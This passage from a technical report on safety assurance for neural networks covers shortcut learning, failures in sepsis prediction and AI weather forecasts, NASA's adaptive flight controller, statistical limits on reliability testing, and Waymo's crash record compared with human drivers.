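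DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a network can pass external validation without relying on signs of disease, because a shortcut may work in the new hospital too. For example, a network that had learned to recognise portable X-ray machines would do well at any hospital that used them for its sickest patients. An assessor therefore needs to know both the score and how the test hospital differs from the training hospitals.

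Better data collection can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a follow-up from 2023, describes networks that are each trained to detect one possible shortcut, such as the sharpness of an image. If such a network separates positive from negative X-rays better than chance, the collection contains that shortcut. Sharpness and contrast both predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public collection that computer scientists assembled. The same tests found no shortcuts in three collections that medical professionals had curated. However, this method can detect only the shortcuts that researchers think to test for.

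### Sepsis alarms

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a patient's risk of sepsis from the electronic medical record and alerts staff when it is high. Wong and colleagues published an external validation from Michigan in 2021. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model had an AUROC of 0.63, caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and was right in 12 per cent of its alerts. At those rates, if 70 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the model catches 23 of them, misses 47 and raises about 170 false alarms.

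This result, often cited as a failure of AI, came from a penalised logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum of items in the record and has no hidden layers. It is therefore evidence about moving any statistical model to a new hospital, not specifically about neural networks. Using a simpler model whose weights people can read does not avoid the problem. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC in external validations at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

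The second version of Epic's sepsis model did much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covers 227,091 hospital stays in four large American health systems and reports AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The lowest nearly equals the first version's best. The model still raised many alerts, most of them false. Its performance also varied enough between institutions that the study recommends each hospital validate the model itself.

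TREWS, another sepsis model in clinical use, also kept much of its performance in a prospective test. The review *Transforming sepsis management* reports that the model's AUROC was 0.97 on its developers' own data and 0.88 in the prospective test, which covered about 590,000 patients at five hospitals. About 27 per cent of the alerts in that test were right. Most were false despite the high AUROC because sepsis is uncommon.

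Ordinary differences between these hospitals were enough to produce the failures, without a new disease or a broken scanner. In Hodge and colleagues' terms, another hospital is well inside the operational design domain, but parts of it can lie outside the region that the model adequately represents. The loss of performance also varies too much for an assessor to reduce the developers' figures by a standard amount.

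### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

In hospital trials, researchers can only guess how much a new patient resembles those in the training data. Weather researchers can control this by removing one kind of storm from the training data and testing whether the network can still forecast it.

Weather forecasting also shows that networks can handle many-valued inputs. FourCastNet, one of the first successful weather networks, takes in 20 atmospheric variables at about a million points around the globe, some 20 million values, and predicts their values six hours ahead. Forecasters extend the prediction to several days by feeding each output back in as the next input. FourCastNet learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining observations with a physical model. The best weather networks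 now often beat physics-based models on average accuracy and run thousands of times faster.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained 25 copies of FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015, five on each of five training sets. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event that is absent from the record. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa). In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hPa corresponds roughly to Category 3 or higher on the five-point scale of hurricane strength, and below 970 hPa to Category 5. They tested the copies on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

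| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
| All Category 3–5 cyclones removed | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Category 3–5 cyclones removed in the western Pacific only | Every western Pacific storm intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Category 3–5 cyclones removed in the North Atlantic only | Every North Atlantic storm intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

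The networks trained without strong cyclones did not extrapolate to them. When Sun and colleagues started a forecast after the storm had already passed the 988 hPa limit, these networks predicted that it would weaken towards the strengths in their training data. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts showed a moderate storm, but a devastating one developed, and nothing in the output indicated an error. Rocha and colleagues considered plausible errors like this more dangerous than absurd ones.

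Standard accuracy scores would not have revealed the weakness either. The networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones. A cyclone's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare.

The single-basin experiments were more encouraging. A network trained without strong Pacific cyclones could apply what it had learned from strong cyclones elsewhere, although its inputs implicitly encode location. It was still generally worse than the network trained on all the data, and matched it on only 3 of 13 western Pacific storms. The training data without any strong tropical cyclones still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help the network forecast strong tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics draw their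 energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing moisture, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the networks had learned a basic physical law of cyclones. High above the surface, the pressure difference that pulls air towards the centre should balance the forces that push it outwards:

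g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed around it, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a term for the Earth's rotation. ERA5 satisfies this equation. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the networks' forecasts did not, even when the training data had included every storm. The successful forecasts were therefore no more consistent with the law than the failed ones, which suggests that the missing examples mattered more than the missing physics. Building the equation into the network might not fix the failures.

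The experiment used only one design, chosen partly because it takes relatively little computing to train. Training the 25 copies still took about 700 GPU-days (a GPU is the type of chip that trains networks). Sun and colleagues expect other weather networks to have the same limitation because they learn in a similar way, but nobody has repeated the full experiment on the largest ones.

### A record in one place, ordinary in another

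In April 2024, a storm brought Dubai about 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over an area of 100 by 100 kilometres. The highest 12-hour average for that area in the training data of three leading weather networks was 33 millimetres. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that, five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS both predicted a peak above 50 millimetres, while FuXi predicted the right time and place but less than 33 millimetres of rain.

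The training data for GraphCast and AIFS contained many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, some with more rain than Dubai's, so the networks need not have extrapolated, although they first appeared to have done so. The 2026 paper calls learning from such storms "translocation", and distinguishes it from extrapolation, or learning from weaker storms in the same place. Its analysis showed that the networks could use information from distant regions, and further training on altered data also pointed to translocation. Sun and colleagues found no evidence of extrapolation, but they could not settle the question because retraining these larger networks from scratch was too expensive. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm quite accurately.

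The distinction clarifies what counts as "novel" for a pedestrian detector. A person on crutches may be easy to detect in a town with no training images if the training data include people on crutches elsewhere. If the data include nobody on crutches, examples of people walking normally may not be enough. An assessor who checks only whether the data covered the town, or only whether they covered Europe, could easily misjudge the risk.

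### Record-breaking weather and the dispute about averages

Warming produces real weather records every year, so models can be tested on novel conditions without deleting storms to create an artificial gap in the data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2020 in which a place on land broke its 1979–2017 record for that month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Many neighbouring points were counted separately for the same event. They count a case as extrapolation only if a variable goes beyond its range in the training data, which is a stricter condition than being outside the convex hull of that data.

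The study compared three neural networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical model. Across all weather, the networks were generally more accurate than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For all three kinds of record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate at nearly every forecast range. The networks forecast too few records and underestimated their severity, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. The networks tended to fail on the same cases as one another, as image classifiers do.

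Earlier case studies gave mixed results. Zhang and colleagues note that networks forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well but did worse than HRES on that year's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better than physical models overall, but did worse on the few that turned suddenly.

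Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, replied that the comparison with HRES was unfair. The three networks had been trained to minimise squared error, which means forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 39 °C, and tomorrow there is an 80 per cent chance of 36 °C and a 20 per cent chance of 41 °C. The average is 37 °C, so the network would never forecast a record. A single run of a physical model gives one possible outcome, so it would forecast 41 °C about one time in five.

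This explains why networks of that kind forecast too few records, but not why their errors are larger than those of HRES when a record occurs. On the days that reach 41 °C, the network's forecast is always 4 degrees too low. A physical model with the same information would be 5 degrees too low on four out of five of those days and exactly right on the rest. Its forecasts would also be 4 degrees too low on average, and its mean squared error would be larger (20 instead of 16). HRES must therefore have had some other advantage on record days, such as better information, finer resolution or a tendency to run warm. The networks that Zhang and colleagues tested may also have had a real weakness.

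The stronger part of the reply is a direct test of newer networks that produce many possible outcomes instead of one average. Wessel and colleagues compared WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 with ECMWF's ensemble, a set of 50 runs of its physical model from slightly different starting points. They used the heat records of 2022 and scored the probabilities with the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²,

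where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if the record occurs and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.49 if the record occurs and 0.09 if it does not, and lower is better. They also included a version of the physical ensemble with a statistical correction based on its past errors, since weather services rarely publish raw output.

| | Physical ensemble | Corrected ensemble | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
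|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | (baseline) | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the set | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Records observed for each one forecast | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

The last row shows whether users can trust the probabilities. The raw physical ensemble forecast too few records and the corrected one too many, while both networks came close to the right number. During the July 2022 heatwave, London's temperature was higher than in any run of the physical ensemble, even in forecasts made 12 hours ahead. The networks still gave a substantial probability to temperatures close to the actual one.

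The ranking depended partly on which data the forecasts were checked against. ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The table uses the operational analysis, which had also supplied training data for the two networks. Measured against ERA5, the networks lost most of their lead, and the physical ensemble was better at forecasting records at three days. Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. There the networks again did better, by 7 to 10 per cent at three days and 16 to 19 per cent at three and a half days.

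Zhang and colleagues had expected networks that forecast probabilities to have similar trouble, because they learn from the same history. Newer evidence suggests otherwise for heat records, though it covers only one year and one variable. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now testing such networks. The heat-record evidence does not contradict the experiments with deleted cyclones. A temperature of 40 °C was unprecedented in London but is common in many other places, so translocation may be enough to forecast it. Wessel and colleagues say they have not ruled out limits on extrapolation.

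Results for tropical cyclones are similarly mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for a storm's position than the physical ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN and GenCast, the network behind WeatherGen, both tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physical ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference. Both networks trained on ERA5, which also understates cyclone winds, and later training on better data did not fully remove the error.

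WeatherNext Cyclones, a newer system, was trained on both atmospheric data and a dedicated database of cyclones. Its developers report in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* that it predicts storm strength better than HAFS, a specialised high-resolution physical model. If independent tests confirm this, part of the earlier weakness came from the training data and not from neural networks themselves. The system has run live since June 2025 and advises forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, who can also compare its predictions with those of physical models.

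### A network that learned in flight

Researchers tested the hospital and weather networks with fixed weights. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System instead let a network keep learning while a pilot flew the aircraft. The aim was to keep a damaged aircraft controllable even if the network had not been trained on that damage. The test aircraft was a heavily modified F-15 fighter with canards, small movable wings ahead of the main ones.

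NASA developed the system in two generations. According to a NASA fact sheet, the first was meant to map how a simulated failure had changed the aircraft's aerodynamics and pass this information to the flight control system. The second responded only to the difference between how the aircraft should have moved and how it moved, without identifying the failure. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* reports that in 2006 this network learned in real time and changed the aircraft's handling while software simulated failures. The flight results below come from the second generation and its successor.

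The second-generation controller had three parts:

- A reference model converted the pilot's stick movements into the motion that a well-behaved aircraft would make.
- A conventional controller used equations for the undamaged aircraft to calculate which positions of the control surfaces would produce that motion.
- The neural network added a correction whenever the aircraft failed to follow the reference model.

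A version with a single weight shows the principle. Let α be the angle at which the wing meets the air, and suppose that damage adds an unexpected pitching acceleration cα, where nobody knows c. The pilot wants an acceleration a, and the controller commands a − wα, where w is the network's weight. The aircraft's acceleration is then

a + (c − w)α,

and the error is (c − w)α. If the weight changes at a rate of g times the error times α, then

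dw/dt = g(c − w)α²,

where g sets the speed of learning. The weight moves towards c and the error disappears, whatever the value of c. The network needs no previous example of the damage, which is a stronger response to novelty than a fixed network can offer. But it learns only while there is an error, so the aircraft has to fly badly for a time before it flies well. It also learns nothing when α is zero, because the damage then has no effect to measure.

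NASA simulated two kinds of failure. The first changed the feedback from the angle α to the canards, which the aircraft needed for stability in pitch. The second froze one of the stabilators, the movable tail surfaces that help control pitch and roll. Pilots flew in formation and tracked another aircraft in a 3g turn, with and without the network. They rated the handling on the Cooper–Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Engineers group these ratings into broad levels, and the goal was to improve the handling by one level.

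In the stability failure test, the network made the aircraft more stable and helped it follow the reference model more closely. Bosworth, a NASA engineer, reports that the network's weights moved in the right direction and that turbulence and sensor noise did not harm the learning. The test was easier than NASA had planned, because the real aircraft was more stable than its aerodynamic model predicted and the simulated damage destabilised it less than expected. The engineers began making the failure more severe.

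The frozen stabilator was harder for the network to handle, and overall the network gave little or no improvement with this failure. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, found that it generally improved the response in pitch but introduced a tendency to pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the aircraft's motion and make it worse. Bosworth attributes this tendency to an interaction between the pilot and the network, which were both adapting to the damaged aircraft at the same time. As with the collision-avoidance networks, a component that worked reasonably on its own could still make the complete system behave badly.

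NASA's engineers analysed these flights and designed an improved adaptive controller to reduce the oscillations. In later flights it performed significantly better than both its predecessor and the controller without adaptation. Because the engineers had already studied the failure, the later flights show that adaptation can work for a known problem, but are weaker evidence that it would work for damage they had not considered.

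Several limits protected the aircraft and its crew:

- Software simulated the failures by holding or offsetting the commands to healthy control surfaces, so switching the experiment off restored a sound aircraft.
- Pilots flew below the speed of sound, within a restricted range of conditions, and tried each failure in a simulator first.
- The network ran on a separate research processor, and a limiter allowed its corrections to change only within a slowly moving band.
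- The system disengaged automatically if it reached its safety limits. Bosworth reports that this happened only after very aggressive inputs by the pilot.

These limits made the flights acceptable without proof that the network would always learn correctly. They also meant that the flights did not test whether the network could save an aircraft with real damage. Kurd and Kelly's criterion of predictable and repeatable behaviour is particularly hard to meet here, because the network's response depends on what the aircraft and the pilot have done since the failure.

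The method also depends on frequent measurements of the network's error, which many safety functions lack. An aircraft's sensors measure many times a second how far its motion differs from the reference model. A pedestrian detector that misses a person has no comparable measurement. The car's other sensors might detect the person in time, but otherwise the mistake may not be discovered until the car hits the person.

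## Operating records and the statistics of rare failures

A car may never register that its detector missed somebody, but a crash leaves a record, so assessors can count how often a system has failed over the hours or miles it has run. This record covers any unfamiliar inputs the system encountered, without anyone having to define "unfamiliar". However, serious failures are rare even among human drivers, so showing that a machine fails less often requires a very large amount of use.

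### The 3/N rule

Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each of N independent trials. The probability that it gets through all of them is (1 − p)^N. If p is 1 in 100, a run of 100 trials has a 37 per cent chance of containing no failure, and a run of 300 has a 5 per cent chance. A clean run of 300 therefore makes it hard to believe that p is as high as 1 in 100. The 95 per cent confidence limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

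(1 − p)^N = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/N.

An error-free test of 30,000 independent images thus supports the claim that the error rate is below 0.0001. Estimating an error rate to within 0.0001 using Hoeffding's inequality takes 184 million images. The rule for error-free tests also works for hours of operation, and the next table applies it to the highest failure rate that each integrity level of IEC 61508 permits.

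| Integrity level | Dangerous failures an hour, at most | Failure-free hours needed | One system running non-stop | 1,000 systems running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 years | 4 months |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 years | 34 years |

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, made the corresponding calculation for driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. The report also calculates the miles needed when failures do occur. The figures below are for 95 per cent confidence. The last row assumes a car whose true rate is 20 per cent below the human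 rate, and gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

| Aim of the test | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate like the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the car is better than people | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

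A test that allows no failures is also hard to pass, even for a good system. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. The chance would be 22 per cent for a car with half the human death rate and 74 per cent for one with a tenth of it. If one death occurs, the distance required for the test rises to about 435 million miles.

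*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND's *Driving to Safety*, and similar estimates by two companies, for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection matters for cars much safer than human drivers. If a car has a tenth of the human death rate, the bell-curve formula gives about 70 million miles, which is too low, because even a perfect record needs 275 million. The objection does not affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact formula, or the 11 billion, which would involve about 100 deaths, enough for the bell curve to be reasonably accurate.

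### From images to hours

An assessor could count a network's errors image by image instead of waiting for crashes, and Lohn calculated the accuracy the network would need. A system that processes ten images a second handles 36 million in 1,000 hours. If every error counts as a failure, a limit of one failure in 1,000 hours requires an accuracy of 0.99999997. That limit is the least demanding in aviation, and the least demanding for cars is 1,000 times stricter. The best ImageNet classifiers at the time misclassified more than one image in 100.

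Lohn's figure is a useful warning about the size of the gap, but a pedestrian detector does not have to meet it, because many errors are harmless. The detector may miss a man walking away from the road, or miss a woman in one image and find her in the next. A dangerous failure usually requires several consecutive errors about somebody in the car's path.

How often a detector misses someone in a run of successive images depends on how strongly its errors in those images are linked. If a detector misses people in 1 per cent of images and a pedestrian is in view for three seconds, or 30 images, the chance of missing her in all 30 is 10⁻⁶⁰ if the errors are independent and 1 in 100 if they are completely dependent. Successive images are nearly identical, so the errors of real detectors are partly dependent and the chance lies somewhere between these two figures. The error rate for single images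 alone therefore does not determine the rate of dangerous failures.

This link between images also affects the 3/N rule. An hour of driving yields 36,000 images, but if the car passes 200 pedestrians in that time, the number of independent trials is closer to 200. An assessor who used 36,000 as N would claim a failure rate 180 times too low.

### The limit on testing

Software engineers faced this problem decades before developers of driverless cars did. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody can establish the failure rates demanded of flight-control software by testing it, because the test would last longer than the aircraft. They also rejected the usual workaround of running two independently written programs side by side. If each program fails in one hour out of 10,000,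 both fail together in one hour out of 100 million only if their failures are independent. To check that by testing, engineers would have to show that joint failures are as rare as one in 100 million hours, which again takes 300 million hours.

The assumption that components fail independently is harder to defend for neural networks, because networks of different designs tend to fail on the same images. The car industry's standard still allows engineers to build a function of the highest integrity level from two components of a lower level, provided the components are sufficiently independent.

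Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a related argument in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a clean record entitles an observer to expect next. Suppose the observer begins by treating all failure rates as equally plausible. After T hours without failure, the probability of a further t hours without failure is

T / (T + t).

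A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the next ten hours, but only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Testing can justify confidence about a period much shorter than the test. To expect a fleet to run for millions of hours without a disaster, an observer must have tested it for far longer than that or had strong grounds for confidence beforehand.

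The American military standard MIL-STD-882E, which Lohn quotes, also warns that engineers can hardly estimate how likely a piece of software is to fail and cannot rely on past records for an estimate.

### Adding prior evidence

Bayesian inference can include those earlier grounds for confidence in the calculation. An assessor starts with a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. A complete prior is hard to justify because it requires a probability for every rate, and when there have been few or no failures, its details can make the conclusion much too optimistic. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is at most ε", and the calculation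 assumes the worst prior consistent with it.

For a required rate r higher than ε, the worst case is easy to find. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most ε. A clean record gives the least support to this belief if the rate is exactly ε, the highest value it allows. It does least to rule out the alternative if the rate is only just above r, because a system that barely misses its target is the most likely to survive the test anyway. After T hours without failure, the confidence that the system meets its target is therefore at least

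θe^(−εT) / [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−rT)].

Suppose that the target is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour and the prior belief concerns a rate of 10⁻⁶.

| Confidence before the test | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 571,000 |
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |

The 3/N rule requires 300,000 hours, although it uses "confidence" in a slightly different sense. An assessor who starts with 50 per cent confidence saves none of those hours, and one who starts with 90 per cent saves almost three-quarters of them. For a target of 10⁻⁸ and a prior belief about 10⁻⁹, even an assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence needs 83 million hours, or about 9,500 years.

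The value of the method therefore depends on where the 90 per cent comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest using evidence from each stage of development, including proofs of local robustness and generalisation bounds. These proofs and bounds are much too limited at present to support a belief about failure rates such as 10⁻⁶ an hour. For conventional software, an assessor can sometimes assign a probability to the program having no faults at all. Zhao and colleagues would like developers to aim for such "possible perfection" in networks too, but they acknowledge that some error is irreducible whenever two people would label the same image differently, as they often would with a dim shape at the roadside.

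The method usefully expresses the assessor's reliance on judgement as a number that others can challenge. Like the 3/N rule, it assumes that the trials are independent, that nobody changes the system, and that the mix of situations the system meets stays the same. Zhao and colleagues expect dependence between trials to matter little when failures are very rare, but they regard changes in the mix of situations as a major challenge for any argument based on use in the field.

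### The record of driverless taxis

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not establish the safety of driverless cars before their release. Waymo, which runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in several American cities, has since accumulated the kind of mileage they described, by carrying passengers. It is the only driverless taxi company with a usable record, because American rules require operators to report crashes but not miles, and Waymo publishes its miles voluntarily. Its former competitor Cruise reported 41 comparable driverless crashes before it stopped in October 2023, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without the distance driven.

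The most thorough outside analysis is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint supported by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. The main difficulty was counting the same kind of crash for machines and people, because driverless-car companies had to report almost any contact, including scrapes that no driver would report to the police. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, involving several companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver. They compared these Waymo crashes, over 50 million miles, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways for both. In the table, a ratio of 1 means that Waymo cars had the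 same crash rate per mile as human drivers.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate ÷ human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

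The overall result is strong, because even the upper end of the interval is well below 1 and the researchers counted every "maybe" against Waymo. The combined human rate gives most weight to the cities where people drive most, but weighting it by where Waymo drove instead changes the ratio only from 0.32 to 0.33. But for pedestrians and cyclists, the intervals are too wide to show any difference between Waymo and human drivers.

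No Waymo car was in a fatal crash in that period, but this is weak evidence of safety. On the same roads, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. (This is higher than 1.09 partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each driver.) At that rate, 50 million miles would bring 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with a one-in-three chance of none.

Waymo's own comparison covers far more driving. On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The counts in the table come from that page or are calculated from its percentages. The intervals are calculated from the counts and assume that the human rate is known exactly.

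| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear crash | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36–58% |

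If the human benchmark is right, these figures settle what the smaller study could not. Only a very large error in the benchmark could reverse the large reduction for pedestrians. The improvement is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, probably because a car can do little to stop the driver behind from hitting it.

The figure for serious injuries needs more caution. Waymo's previous edition, which covers the 170.7 million miles up to December 2025, also implies three such crashes, so the company added 100 million miles to its record without adding a serious crash. But Waymo lists a crash's severity as unknown until it obtains the police report, so the latest count may rise. The figures for single cities also need caution. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes over 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, and a car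 no better than they are would have a 15 per cent chance of having none.

### Disputes about the human benchmark

Waymo's counts depend on events that it must report by law, but estimating the crash rate of human drivers takes more judgement. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues used 1.27. Two adjustments explain much of the difference. Waymo adds unreported injury crashes, which are 32 per cent of the total according to a federal estimate, and it gives more weight to the dense parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues made neither adjustment, and compared Waymo with a wider region that includes Oakland.

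Both adjustments are reasonable. Dense streets have more crashes per mile, so a taxi that works in them should not be compared with drivers in quiet suburbs. Still, the adjustments affect the estimated size of the benefit. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes across all five cities would be 74 per cent instead of 82. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, whereas Teoh and colleagues' figures give 76 per cent fewer. Every version of the comparison favours Waymo, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

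Teoh and colleagues point out other weaknesses. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that Waymo drove more on slow streets. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo supplied the mileage figures. The analysis is also not fully independent of Waymo, since two of its three authors had earlier helped the company's researchers write a checklist for such studies.

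A more basic objection is that the average driver is a low standard. The human crash rate includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not make a driverless car "safe". Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Waymo agrees that crash comparisons do not establish whether a car is safe enough, and leaves that question to the safety case it prepares before each release.

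Integrity levels are defined by the rate of dangerous failures per hour. At 25 miles an hour, the fleet's 271.3 million miles take about 11 million hours. Three serious crashes in that time are about 3 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, with a 95 per cent upper limit of about 7 × 10⁻⁷. This would fall within the range for level 2 if serious crashes were the only dangerous failures, but a car can also fail dangerously without hitting anyone, and some of the crashes may have been entirely another driver's fault. To demonstrate the rate for level 4, the fleet would need to drive 7.5 billion miles without a dangerous failure, about 28 times its record so far.

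### What the miles cover

Waymo's record is the best evidence so far that a system built around neural networks can cope with the variety of ordinary streets. The cars must have met many scenes that their developers never imagined. An assessor can count these scenes as handled at the measured rate without knowing what they were.

But the record weights each condition by how often it occurred, so very poor performance in a rare condition may not show up in it. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 involves some unusual condition, in which the car has serious crashes at 100 times the average human rate. In 271 million miles, the fleet would drive about 27,000 miles in that condition and have 0.6 serious crashes there on average, with a 57 per cent chance of having none. These crashes hardly affect the fleet's overall rate while the condition remains rare. If the company expands to a city where the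 condition occurs in one mile out of 50, crashes in that condition alone would bring the fleet's serious-crash rate in that city to twice the human rate.

Waymo states that its present cities have no appreciable snowfall, so its comparison contains no evidence about driving in snow. The published rates also exclude motorways. Teoh and colleagues warn against applying their results to Waymo's future locations or to other companies. For Austin, where Waymo had driven only about half a million miles, they report two crashes and a rate 3 per cent above the human one. With so little data, Waymo's true crash rate there could be far lower or far higher than the human rate.

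Software changes raise a similar problem, because the 3/N rule applies to a system that stays the same, while a fleet's record combines many versions. Waymo's cars drove about 92 million miles in its four older markets in the first half of 2026, and at that pace 275 million miles take about a year and a half. If the company changes its software more often than that, no single version will cover that distance. An assessor can apply evidence from one version to the next only by arguing that the change did not make anything worse, but D'Amour and colleagues found that retraining can alter a network's behaviour in unusual conditions while its ordinary test score stays the same.

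Finally, a crash rate measures the safety of the whole system. Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar, lidar and detailed maps, and staff can assist them remotely. The camera network could be missing pedestrians whom the lidar detects, and this would not show up in the crash record. If another manufacturer installed the same network in a car that had only cameras, Waymo's 271 million miles would be very weak evidence that the new car was safe.

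## Investigations of driverless and driver-assistance failures

Investigators can sometimes work out which part of a car failed, which crash rates do not show. They use the data the car stored, the design of its software and interviews with the people responsible. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates selected accidents and publishes its findings. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car safety and can press manufacturers to recall cars. For a driverless car, a recall usually means a software update.

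### The Tempe crash

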